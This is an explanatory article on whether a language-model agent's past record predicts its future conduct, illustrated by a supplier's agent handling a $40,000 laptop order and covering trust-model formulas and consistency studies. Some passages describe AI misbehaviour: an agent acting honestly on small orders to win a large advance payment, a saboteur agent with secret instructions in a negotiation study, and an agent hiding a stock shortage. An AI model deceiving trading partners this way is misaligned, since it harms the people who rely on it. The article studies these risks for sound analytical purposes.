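# Does a language-model agent's past behaviour predict its future behaviour?

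## What is a language-model agent, and what is a track record meant to show?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses software tools to work through a task over several steps. Companies use these agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some agents now deal with other companies' agents. Researchers in computational trust have long studied how one program should estimate what another will do next from their past dealings. Their methods depend on the other program having fairly settled habits that a record can reveal, but language-model agents may not have such habits.

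A small firm might run a purchasing agent that has spent several months buying printer paper, cables and similar supplies from one supplier. The supplier's own agent has handled every order, quoting the price, confirming the stock, taking the payment and booking the courier. All forty orders, of about $100 each, arrived complete and on time. The firm now needs $40,000 worth of laptops, ten times the total value of the past orders. The supplier's agent offers a good price and asks for payment in advance, and the buyer's agent must decide whether to place the order.

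The case is slightly ahead of ordinary practice. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, vendors already offer agents to assemble carts and place reorders, although the industry has no shared framework for identity, permissions, audit trails and responsibility. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several sectors and found that most customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. Few companies were deliberately connecting agents to one another, but consumers' own agents had begun to use those companies' services.

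### From a language model to an agent

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

Because of the sampling, the same input can lead to different outputs. Even an unaltered agent therefore has only some probability of handling an order correctly, and one good result is a single sample. If the supplier's agent had a one-in-twenty chance of mishandling each small order, independently of the others, it would still handle forty orders correctly about 13 per cent of the time.

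The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training, and on the text that comes before. In most deployed agents, the weights stay fixed while the agent works. If the supplier's agent treats the forty-first order differently from the fortieth, the cause must be random sampling, a difference in the text, or a change someone made to the system.

A model on its own only produces text. An operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent) turns it into an agent by adding a harness, the software that runs the model's steps, passes it information and carries out its tool calls. Reid and colleagues describe the result as a loop of planning, acting and observing. In the supplier's case, the text might begin with a system prompt, which contains the supplier's standing instructions on prices, stock and refunds, followed by the buyer's message asking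 for twenty boxes of A4 paper. The model produces a request to look up the item, in a format the harness recognises. The harness queries the stock database and adds the answer to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and may produce a quotation. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, similarly define an agent's responses as repeated calls to one model, with memory logs or tool outputs appended as needed.

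Memory usually works through the text as well. The harness saves notes after an order and may retrieve some of them for the next one. Notes that it doesn't retrieve have no effect. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant whose privacy instructions are kept in a memory store. Those instructions cannot constrain the assistant's next action unless they reach the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at once. The same would be true of a saved rule that a human must approve any order over $10,000.

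### The parts of an agent, and how many of them a buyer can see

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) divides an agent into six parts that can each be replaced without changing the others. The table applies this division to the supplier's agent.

| Part | In the supplier's agent | What the buyer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained language model | Sometimes the model family, seldom the exact version |
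| Orchestration | The harness: what runs when, and where a human must approve | Very little |
| Memory | Saved notes on customers and past orders | Nothing |
| Prompt | The supplier's standing instructions | Usually nothing |
| Action interface | Access to the stock database, payments and courier bookings | The services on offer, but not the tools behind them |
| Runtime context | The text in front of the model at this step | Its own messages and the replies |

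An agent's configuration consists of its model, instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software at a given moment. Its runtime context changes at every step, even when the configuration stays the same.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2024) uses the same six initials as Hu and colleagues for the parts of an agent (L, O, M, P, A and R), but its O stands for the agent's objective, its P for perception and its R for "rethink", a review of results after each action. A larger disagreement is over which parts make an agent the same agent over time. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), the lasting part is an identity record, private memory and a body of code, prompts and tools, while the model, the harness and the host computer are replaceable. On that account, a supplier who switches to another company's model still has the same agent, provided that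 the records and code carry over properly. This may be a sensible way to keep accounts or assign responsibility. But it is little help to a buyer who wants to know what will happen to $40,000, because a new model can act differently on the same notes and instructions.

Much of this secrecy is deliberate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks, and its specification includes the aim that agents should cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the other side gets an "agent card" stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. It can then track a task's status and receive messages and finished work. There are decent commercial reasons for this, since a supplier is unlikely to want customers to read the instruction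 that sets its lowest acceptable price.

Public documents fill few of the gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had published about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Twenty-three were fully closed-source as products. Almost all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so an outsider could often make a reasonable guess at the family. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself, rather than its underlying model. The operator may also have incomplete information. A business that configures an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour, and the platform's owner cannot anticipate every use.

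A name on a card therefore identifies much less than it seems to. Hu and colleagues note that one name can cover a group of agents running on different models, and that the operator can replace parts while the name stays the same. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, add that an operator might claim to be running one kind of agent while running another. The buyer in the example has forty results under one name, but probably cannot check whether they all came from one configuration.

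### Disposition, context, trust and reputation

People who use a track record to predict behaviour usually assume that it reveals a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in a certain range of situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disposition as having "characteristic manifestations" under certain "stimulus conditions". The standard example, also used in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999), is a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, striking the glass is the stimulus condition, and shattering is the manifestation.

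The range of situations matters as much as the tendency. If a glass has survived forty taps with a teaspoon, it will probably survive another, but this is little evidence that it would survive a hammer. Similarly, "delivers as agreed" is an incomplete description of the supplier's agent unless it includes the conditions, such as small orders for goods in stock from a customer who pays at once.

Those conditions are part of the context. In discussions of trust, "context" means everything that differs between interactions apart from the model itself, including the wording of the request, the task, the tools, the stakes and the history between the parties. This is broader than the text in the model's context window.

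Direct-experience trust is an estimate of how an agent will behave, based on one's own past dealings with it. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015), which reviews research on trust between software agents, describes past outcomes as evidence from which one agent makes "an educated guess" about another. In the simplest method, the agent making the guess scores each dealing as good or bad and feeds the scores into a formula.

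Researchers saw early on that such scores do not automatically carry over from one kind of dealing to another. *Two Social Concepts in Virtual Communities* (2021) describes a model in which an agent grades its experiences on four levels, from very good to very bad, and stores the context with each grade, so that it always trusts another agent for something in particular. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) also treats trust as specific to a service, so a network that offers several services needs a separate copy of the trust mechanism for each. A buyer that kept records this way might have forty good marks under "office supplies" and none under "laptops". That is prudent, but somebody still has to decide which dealings count as the same kind. Sorting them by the label on the goods would put a $40,000 order for printer paper in the same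 class as a $100 one, which may be a mistake.

*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) defines reputation as an evaluation of an agent's reliability that rests on hearsay and may change each time someone repeats it. But *Rational Trust Modeling* (2017) applies the word even to a score based on a buying agent's own good and bad experiences with a seller. It is still useful to separate hearsay from direct experience, because witnesses may be mistaken or lying, a risk that a buyer avoids when it relies on its own past orders.

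Hu and colleagues point out that reputation both gives information about likely conduct and punishes bad conduct. An Uber driver with low ratings, for example, may lose passengers and eventually access to the platform. A private record can do both on a smaller scale, since the buyer can go elsewhere. Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation does either for language-model agents. However, a record could be a good basis for prediction even if the agent were indifferent to losing a customer, provided that its behaviour was regular enough.

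### Competence, goodwill and incentives

The question "Will the order go well?" combines several things that a record might show. Hu and colleagues use "trust" to mean a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of what one expects of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Hammond and colleagues distinguish parties who cannot be relied on because they are incompetent from those who have strategic reasons not to do their part.

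Competence is the easiest quality to judge from the forty orders. The supplier's agent repeatedly found the right items, charged the right amounts and sent them to the right address. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, meaning success under given conditions, from reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials. A long record is better evidence of reliability than a single demonstration, but only for the tasks in the record. A laptop order may involve warranties, import paperwork and a choice among similar models, none of which came up in the paper orders.

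Honesty or goodwill is harder to see, because a transaction tests it only when dishonesty would have been possible and advantageous. If the stock database was always right and the goods were always on the shelf, the supplier's agent never had to choose between admitting a shortage and hiding it. The forty deliveries would look the same whether the agent is generally truthful or just had nothing to lie about. The buyer might learn more from one awkward order, on which the agent volunteered that it had overcharged by $12, than from the other thirty-nine.

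Sensitivity to incentives is how an agent's conduct changes when the gain from cheating, or the penalty for getting caught, rises or falls. Forty orders of about the same value show little about it, because the incentives barely varied. Hammond and colleagues warn that high stakes may create extreme pressure to defect, even when there are assurances about an agent's day-to-day performance. In the example, keeping the money for one small order would gain the supplier $100 and probably lose it a customer, while keeping the advance payment would gain it $40,000.

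The supplier, not the language model, gets that money, so the incentive may influence the humans, who can rewrite the prompt before the big order or hold back the shipment regardless of what the agent has promised. The incentive may also influence the model if its training or instructions push it towards a sales target. The buyer sees only the outcome, which depends on both the model and its operator.

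### The question in exact form

The supplier's agent runs on a model *m*, and each order has a context *x*. The buyer needs to know P(good | *m*, *x*), the probability of a good outcome for that model in that context. The record gives the outcomes in forty contexts, *x*₁ to *x*₄₀. The question is how well it predicts the outcome in *x*₄₁, when *x*₄₁ may differ from all forty and the agent may no longer run on *m*.

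If *x*₄₁ resembles the earlier contexts in every respect that affects behaviour, and the model is the same, the forty outcomes are a sample of the behaviour the buyer wants to predict, and the buyer can use ordinary statistics to estimate it. If *x*₄₁ differs in such a respect, the buyer needs a further premise about how behaviour in one context relates to behaviour in another. That premise has to come from something other than the forty outcomes, such as experiments on how agents of this kind respond when one feature of the situation changes.

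The forty-first order may repeat the fortieth, differing only by a new random draw, or it may involve new wording, a new task, higher stakes or some sign that it is a test. By then the operator may have changed the model, the prompt or the tools, and the agent's memory may include the forty earlier orders. The supplier or its agent may also have handled the small orders honestly in order to be trusted with a large one.

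## How do classical trust models turn past outcomes into a prediction?

Classical trust models assume that the next order's outcome comes from the same process as the earlier ones. In the probabilistic models described by Sassone, Krukow and Nielsen (2007), the designer first decides what kind of process produces the other agent's behaviour, and an algorithm then uses the agent's history to estimate the unknown numbers in that process. The simplest case has only one unknown number, the probability *p* that an order goes well.

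### The Beta Reputation System

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a score for online traders based on statistical theory, because most existing scores were rules of thumb. The method treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any dealings.

The buyer then sees *r* successes and *s* failures. If the true probability of success is *p*, the chance of getting that particular sequence is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. Values of *p* that make the record likely become more plausible, and values that make it unlikely become less so. The result is a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution, with parameters α = *r* + 1 and β = *s* + 1. The average of this curve is α/(α + β), so:

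expected success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eighteen successes and two failures give an estimate of 19/22, or 0.864. This is lower than the observed rate of 0.9 because the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the buyer's record, which moves every estimate towards one-half. With no record at all the estimate is 0.5, and after a single success it is 0.667. The effect shrinks as the record grows, so 180 successes and 20 failures give 0.896. The forty clean orders from the supplier's agent give 41/42, or 0.976.

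Feedback can be partly positive and partly negative. For example, a buyer could record a complete but late delivery as half a success and half a failure. Jøsang and Ismail also let an observation's weight depend on the value of the transaction, so that small transactions do not affect the score too much.

For the laptop order, this choice affects the score more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the buyer weights each past order by its value as a fraction of the $40,000 now at stake. Forty orders of $100 then add up to one-tenth of an observation, and the score is 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that the model gives with no evidence. If each delivery counts as a full observation instead, the score is 0.976. Jøsang and Ismail give no rule for choosing the weights, and the right weights can't be worked out from the deliveries alone.

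### The forgetting factor and its cost

In the basic formula, only the totals matter. Two failures last week count the same as two failures three years ago. Jøsang and Ismail point out that an agent may change its behaviour over time, so they add a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks old evidence at each step. When a new outcome arrives, the buyer multiplies both running totals by λ and then adds the new outcome:

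new *r* = λ × old *r* + 1 after a success, or λ × old *r* after a failure

The total for failures works the same way. If λ is 1, the buyer forgets nothing, and if λ is 0, only the latest outcome counts.

With λ at 0.9, the order of outcomes affects the score. Eighteen successes followed by two failures give 0.73, while two failures followed by eighteen successes give 0.88. The score also drops faster when an agent starts failing. After twenty-five successes, seven failures in a row bring it below one-half, compared with twenty-six without forgetting.

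But giving older outcomes less weight limits how much the buyer can learn. The latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, however long the record is. A flawless agent's score can therefore never pass (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.917. Twenty clean orders already give 0.907 and forty give 0.916, so even ten thousand would add almost nothing.

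A buyer who pays in advance only when the estimate is at least 95 per cent would never do so under this setting. Raising λ to 0.99 raises the maximum estimate to 101/102, or 0.990, but then it takes twenty failures instead of seven to bring the estimate below one-half in the earlier example. Jøsang and Ismail recommend choosing λ according to how quickly the other agent is likely to change. This is hard to do for the supplier's agent, which might stay the same for a year and then get a new model overnight.

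### FIRE: a rating and its reliability

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, present a model called FIRE that combines several kinds of evidence, including reports from witnesses and references that an agent supplies about itself. The component for direct experience is "interaction trust". After each dealing, the buyer's agent rates the supplier's agent from −1 to +1 on a particular point, such as quality or honesty. The trust value *T* is a weighted average of these ratings:

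*T* = Σ ωᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ ωᵢ, where ωᵢ = e^(−Δtᵢ/λ)

Here *v*ᵢ is a rating, Δtᵢ is its age and ωᵢ is its weight. Huynh and colleagues also use λ, but for a length of time that sets how fast ratings lose weight. In their default settings, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds of trading, and each agent keeps only the ten latest ratings of each partner.

An average of +1 might come from one rating or from ten, so FIRE pairs the trust value with a reliability figure, which is the product of two quantities:

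- rating reliability, 1 − e^(−γΣωᵢ), which rises towards 1 as the total weight of the ratings grows. With the default value of γ, one fresh rating gives 0.5.
- deviation reliability, 1 − ½(Σ ωᵢ|*v*ᵢ − *T*| / Σ ωᵢ), which falls as the ratings scatter around their average.

Deviation reliability distinguishes a consistently mediocre supplier from an erratic one. If every rating is 0, the average is 0 and the deviation reliability is 1. If equally weighted ratings are half +1 and half −1, the average is still 0 but the deviation reliability is 0.5. Huynh and colleagues say this measure can fall to 0, but with ratings between −1 and +1 the formula cannot go below 0.5.

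Suppose the forty paper and cable orders came one per round and each earned a rating of +1. The buyer's agent keeps the last ten ratings. Just after the fortieth order, their weights total about 5.8, so the trust value is +1 and its reliability is 0.98. If thirty rounds then pass without an order, every weight shrinks by the same proportion, so the trust value stays at +1 but its reliability drops to 0.06. The Beta Reputation System applies its forgetting factor only when new feedback arrives, so a supplier that has been idle for a year keeps its old score.

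Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, where each purchase gave the consumer a gain between −10 and +10. Some consumers chose providers using the full model, some using SPORAS, an older centralised reputation system, and some at random. When the providers did not change, FIRE users were gaining about 5.5 per purchase by their tenth purchase, compared with 3.6 for SPORAS users. Much of this early advantage came from references and witnesses. Consumers relying on direct experience alone needed more than 100 purchases to reach a reasonable gain, and even then they gained less than consumers with access to references did after five.

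The simulations also included providers that changed. In one experiment, each provider had a 10 per cent chance per round of becoming somewhat better or worse. In another, it had a 2 per cent chance of switching to a different profile, such as from good to bad. FIRE users did less well than in the static market but still made a clear profit. However, when all 100 providers performed at random, FIRE users did no better than those who chose blindly, because there were no lasting differences between providers for the ratings to reflect.

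These are fair tests of how well the model handles change over time, but they don't cover changes in the task, because every provider offered the same single service and changed at times unrelated to what the consumer requested.

### TRAVOS: confidence in an estimate

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) scores each dealing as a success if the other agent fulfils its contract and as a failure otherwise. It calculates trust from the same beta distribution as Jøsang and Ismail and also assumes no prior knowledge of the agent, so 18 successes and 2 failures again give 0.864. Its main addition for direct experience is a measure of confidence, the probability that the true value of *p* lies within a chosen margin ε of the estimate. This probability is the share of the area under the beta curve that falls within that margin.

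| Record | Trust value | Confidence, with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 successes, 2 failures | 0.864 | 0.51 |
| 180 successes, 20 failures | 0.896 | 0.98 |
| 40 successes, no failures | 0.976 | 0.96 |

The agent relies on its own experience unless the confidence is below a set minimum, in which case it asks others about theirs.

The confidence of 0.96 in the supplier's agent is correct only if all forty past orders and the forty-first, for the laptops, share one value of *p*. It accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of observations, but not for doubt about whether those observations are relevant to the next order.

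Teacy and colleagues explicitly assume that all the interactions in a record involve similar obligations, and they recommend assessing different obligations separately. They also concede that TRAVOS treats behaviour as unchanging, which they call an "unsafe assumption" in many cases. Their simulated providers met that assumption, since each of the 101 had a fixed probability of success, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The estimates became more accurate as direct dealings accumulated, which shows that the method works when behaviour is fixed, but the simulation didn't test whether any real agent behaves that way.

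### What the estimates assume

The record must belong to the agent the buyer is about to deal with. Jøsang and Ismail assume that every agent has proved its identity and cannot change it. The name on the supplier's agent card doesn't prove which model and instructions are behind it, or guarantee that they will stay the same (see the previous section).

The outcomes must also result from the agent's own actions. If a courier loses a parcel, the buyer may mark down an agent that did everything right. The opposite mistake, crediting the agent for someone else's work, is probably harder to notice. For example, some of the forty successes might have happened only because an employee of the supplier corrected the agent's errors before the goods left the warehouse.

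Stationarity is the assumption that the probabilities governing the agent's behaviour do not change over time. Exchangeability is the stricter assumption that every ordering of the same successes and failures is equally probable. The order then contains no information, so the buyer needs to keep only the totals. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable series of successes and failures behaves like repeated draws with one fixed but unknown *p*, which is the situation the beta formula describes.

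An agent can be stationary without being exchangeable. Suppose the supplier's stock database breaks down occasionally, for about a week at a time, and the rate of breakdowns never changes. Failures then come in runs, so a failure yesterday makes a failure today more likely.

For a trust estimate, the setting of each dealing must also be uninformative. If the buyer shuffled the labels "paper", "cables" and "laptops" among the past orders, the shuffled record should predict the next order just as well.

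Recency weighting helps with some of these problems and does nothing for others:

| Assumption | How it might fail for the supplier's agent | What recency weighting does |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent behind the name | The operator installs a new model and keeps the old name | The old model's results fade, but only as time passes or new results arrive |
| Outcomes correctly attributed | An employee quietly corrects the agent's mistakes | Nothing |
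| Stationarity | The agent's error rate creeps up over several months | Helps if the change is slow compared with the rate of forgetting |
| Order carries no information | Failures come in runs | Helps somewhat, because a recent run of failures lowers the score |
| Setting carries no information | The agent handles paper well and laptops badly | Nothing |

Hu and colleagues argue that trust models of this kind assume lasting identity and stable behaviour instead of checking for them. This criticism is fair for TRAVOS and the basic beta formula, but slightly overstated for the forgetting factor, which Jøsang and Ismail included because agents change, and for FIRE, which its designers tested with changing providers.

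Even so, forgetting corrects only roughly for changes in behaviour. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) examines a beta score with forgetting when an agent's behaviour follows a hidden Markov model. In such a model, the agent moves between states that an observer cannot see, such as "database working" and "database down", each with its own probability of success. The paper derives an exact formula for the error in the estimate, so that designers can see the implications of their choice of method. It also criticises earlier research for either ignoring changing behaviour or dealing with it in ad hoc ways.

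The old formula can work well even for language-model agents when their aims stay fixed. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran series of twenty negotiations among five such agents, one of which had secret instructions to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the others counted the good and bad behaviour they had seen from each participant, and a version of the Beta Reputation System with a forgetting factor of 0.9 turned the counts into scores. In the main experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 90 to 95 per cent of their assessments.

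The issues changed from one negotiation to the next, so the participants were not just repeating one task. But they kept the same names and instructions throughout, which is much more stability than a buyer can count on.

The scores were also better as a ranking than as probabilities. Honest agents ended up with scores of about 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5. A buyer who saw only a score of 0.5 could not have told the saboteur from an agent with no track record. Sarker and colleagues trace this pattern to the evidence that the agents reported, which included much less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by everyone else.

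### A record that mixes two kinds of task

The most serious of these failures needs no change in the agent at all. Suppose that the supplier's agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time in context A, which covers small orders for goods in stock, and 50 per cent of the time in context B, which covers large orders for goods that the supplier must first obtain from a manufacturer. These rates never change. Of the orders in the buyer's record, 95 per cent come from A and 5 per cent from B. The overall success rate is:

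0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9655

The pooled estimate is therefore about 0.97. It predicts well how often the agent will succeed if the mix of orders stays the same. But the buyer knows that the next order is of type B, for which the true probability of success is 0.50.

An error this large could reverse a decision. Suppose another seller, certain to deliver, charges $44,000 for the same laptops, and the buyer would have to buy from that seller if the $40,000 advance payment were lost. The expected cost of using the supplier's agent is about $41,500 if its success rate is 0.9655, which is less than the other seller's price, but $62,000 if the rate is 0.50, which is more.

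More data of the same kind does not help. A typical record of 100 orders would give a beta score of about 0.956, and a typical record of 1,000 would give about 0.965. The estimate settles on a figure that is wrong by 0.47 for this order. The buyer also becomes more certain of that figure, since TRAVOS's confidence, with a margin of 0.05, would be practically 1 for the longer record.

FIRE's reliability measure gives little warning either. If each success is rated +1 and each failure −1, the deviation reliability over a long record would be about 0.93. The default settings keep only ten ratings, so there is a 60 per cent chance that the buyer's agent would have no type B orders left in its record.

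Recency weighting cannot solve the problem, because it weights a rating by its age and not by the kind of order it came from. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score would average about 0.89. That is slightly closer to the truth for type B orders, but only because the forgetting factor pulls all scores towards one-half, which makes the estimate worse for type A orders, where the true figure is 0.99.

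Forgetting can even give almost no weight to the one useful observation. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues note in *Reputation assessment*, a review of trust and reputation systems, that an old dealing in the same context may be highly relevant, while a recent one in a completely different context probably isn't. Suppose the buyer had ordered laptops from the supplier once, just before the forty small orders, and the laptops never arrived. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, that failure would now count for about 1.5% of an observation, while the latest box of printer paper would count for a whole one.

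A buyer could keep separate scores for separate contexts, as some trust models do. If five of the past orders were of type B and three of those succeeded, the beta formula applied to them alone gives 4/7, or 0.57. Five orders are too few for a reliable estimate, but 0.57 is much closer to 0.50 than the pooled figure is. In the original example, where all forty orders were small, the second context has no outcomes, so its score is 0.5, the same as for a supplier the buyer had never dealt with.

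## Do language models behave consistently from one trial and one task to the next?

Scoring laptop orders separately stops the paper and cable orders from inflating the laptop score, but it also ignores whatever those forty orders might reveal about how the agent handles laptop orders. The forty orders would be useful evidence if agents that handle one kind of order well usually handle other kinds well too. Psychologists have studied a similar question about people since the 1920s, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

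Test-retest reliability is how closely measurements of the same agent agree when repeated under the same conditions. Cross-situational consistency is how far differences between agents in one kind of situation recur in other kinds. Researchers usually express each as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose a buyer measured how punctual twenty suppliers' agents were with orders for paper and then with orders for laptops. A correlation near 1 would mean that the agents kept almost the same relative positions, while 0 would mean that an agent's position for paper did not help predict its position for laptops.

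### How consistent are people?

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May compared schoolchildren's honesty in different situations and found a correlation of only about 0.20 between any two situations. Theodore Newcomb studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He kept daily records of how outgoing each boy was, including how much of the time the boy talked at meals, and found an average correlation between situations of about 0.14.

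In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel argued that psychologists were wrong to expect a trait such as conscientiousness to rank people in the same order in every situation. He reviews the dispute this started in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004). *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, cites the 1968 book for the finding that correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed 0.30.

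Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measurement of a person. A normally punctual person may arrive late once because of a cancelled train, but such accidents tend to balance out over many occasions, so an average over many acts is much more stable than any single act.

### Why a good average can be a poor guide to one act

Some arithmetic shows how both men could be right. Suppose that single acts in different situations correlate at 0.30. We can then treat each act as the sum of a lasting part, which accounts for 30% of the variation between people, and a passing part, which accounts for the other 70%.

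Averaging ten acts leaves the lasting part of the variation at 0.3 but cuts the passing part from 0.7 to 0.07. The lasting part is then 0.3/0.37, or 0.81, of the variation in the averages, which is also the correlation between two such averages. A single further act still has its full passing part, so its correlation with a ten-act average is lower, at 0.3/√0.37, or 0.49.

For *n* acts and a correlation of *r* between single acts, the formulas are:

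average with another average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

average with one further act = *r* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Going from ten past acts to forty hardly improves prediction of the next one, and no record, however long, can raise the correlation above 0.55. This limit matters to the firm about to pay $40,000 in advance, because it needs to predict a single act. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook passage, notes that someone choosing a roommate or an employee wants to know how a person will act over a long period. A firm choosing a stationery supplier for the coming year also needs a long-run prediction, and Epstein's averages suggest that past behaviour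 can support one.

Even 0.53 is probably too high for that firm, because the table assumes that the past acts came from a variety of situations, and all forty of the firm's orders were small ones for goods in stock. Suppose that 0.3 of the variation between agents is common to all kinds of order, another 0.3 is specific to small orders, and the remaining 0.4 changes from one order to the next. Averaging forty small orders nearly eliminates the part that changes from order to order but leaves the part specific to small orders unchanged. The correlation between that average and one laptop order is then 0.3/√0.61, or 0.38.

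All of these figures describe differences between agents, not how well a buyer can predict what one agent will do. If every supplier's agent delivered 99 per cent of small orders and 98 per cent of large ones, the few failures would be due to luck and the correlation would be close to 0, but the buyer could still rely on any of the agents. A low correlation is a problem for the buyer only when agents differ enough for the choice between them to matter.

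Mischel has a different objection, that averaging discards real regularities. In one study, he and a colleague observed college students' conscientiousness in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. A student could be more conscientious than most in one setting and less so than most in another, but behaved much the same each time a similar situation arose. A later study at a summer camp found that how aggressive a child was when other children teased him did not strongly predict how aggressive he was when an adult warned him. Mischel gives the example of two people who look identical when their aggression is averaged. One is harsh to people he has power over and friendly to those with power over him, while the other does the reverse.

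Some philosophers have used findings like these to question whether most people have broad virtues such as compassion. But they accept that people have stable habits in narrow situations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

An agent might handle every small order carefully and every large one carelessly, so scoring each kind of order separately can help.

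### Which habits do agents carry from task to task?

Agents leave much fuller records than Newcomb's campers did. Each run produces a trajectory, a log of the agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls and their results. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. They removed unsuitable ones, kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and harness, and analysed the remaining 27,803. These cover 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task, from software engineering to office work.

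For each trajectory, 318 features were calculated. Of these, 211 describe the agent's actions, such as how much of the trajectory is planning or how often a plan follows a reflection on earlier steps. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the actions step by step. The other 107 features come from word counts, such as how often the agent writes "we" or uses words that express certainty.

An agent's behaviour also depends on the task and the harness, so Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each kind of task and each harness raises or lowers a behavioural feature, and subtracted that amount before looking for habits that belong to the model. This is sensible for studying models, but a buyer uses a model inside one particular harness, which still affects how the agent behaves.

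Each feature then had to pass three tests:

| Test | What Zhao and colleagues calculated | Minimum | Features left from 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Agreement between two random halves of a model's runs on one kind of task | 0.70 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Correlation between models' averages on one kind of task and on another | 0.30 | 118 |
| Telling models apart | Share of the variation that lies between models | 0.10 | 79 |

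The stability test removes features whose average depends on a few unusual runs. For every model on every kind of task, Zhao and colleagues split the runs at random, averaged the feature in each half and correlated the two sets of averages. Because each average used only half the runs, they corrected the correlation upwards with the first formula above, setting *n* to 2. The minimum of 0.70 is conventional in psychological testing.

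The consistency test removes features that distinguish models on some kinds of task but not on others. For each pair of tasks, it correlates the models' averages on the two, then it averages these correlations across pairs. A pair counted if at least four models had runs on both tasks, although a correlation based on four models is very rough. Zhao and colleagues set the minimum average correlation at 0.30 so that a feature had to be at least as consistent across tasks as human traits typically are across situations.

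The last test uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. At the minimum of 0.10, nine-tenths of the variation lies between runs of the same model.

About a quarter of the features survived, 79 in all, which is evidence that models have some lasting habits. Many of these passed the consistency test by a wide margin. The use of "we", for example, had an average correlation of 0.71 across tasks. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. Of the surviving features, 18 of the 31 action features and 38 of the 48 word features passed in all twelve repetitions.

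These figures are much higher than Newcomb's 0.14, but the correlations across tasks are between averages of many runs. The intraclass correlation is a better guide to a single run, because it is also the expected correlation between two single runs of the same model. At the minimum intraclass correlation of 0.10, an average of forty runs would correlate only 0.29 with the next run, and no number of runs could raise that above 0.32. Most of the surviving features exceeded the minimum, but the highest value was 0.49, for "we", and 18 of the 31 action features were below 0.20.

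A change of task lowers the correlation further. One feature that passed, the share of reasoning in the last third of a run, had a stability of 0.90 and a consistency of 0.30. If each average covers thirty runs, a model's average on one kind of task would correlate only about 0.15 with a single run on another kind. A buyer has to make roughly this kind of prediction.

A feature can also fail the last test because all models behave alike. If every model always asked for permission before spending money, there would be no variation between models, and the feature would be excluded even though the behaviour was perfectly predictable. The 79 features are therefore habits that distinguish one model from another, and they don't cover every behaviour a user can predict.

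### Planning and style are not honesty

Zhao and colleagues grouped the surviving features into six factors. A "planful" model writes out its next action at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one spends much of each step analysing what it has just observed. The other four factors concern language. They include "talkative" (writing full sentences instead of terse notes), "energetic" (describing its own checking with phrases such as "let me check") and "absolutist" (often using words such as "never" and "always").

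The other language factor, misleadingly named "responsible", measures whether a model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, with words such as "we", "please" and "thanks". A supplier's agent could score highly on it while hiding a shortage. Across models, scores on this factor correlated negatively with task success (−0.31).

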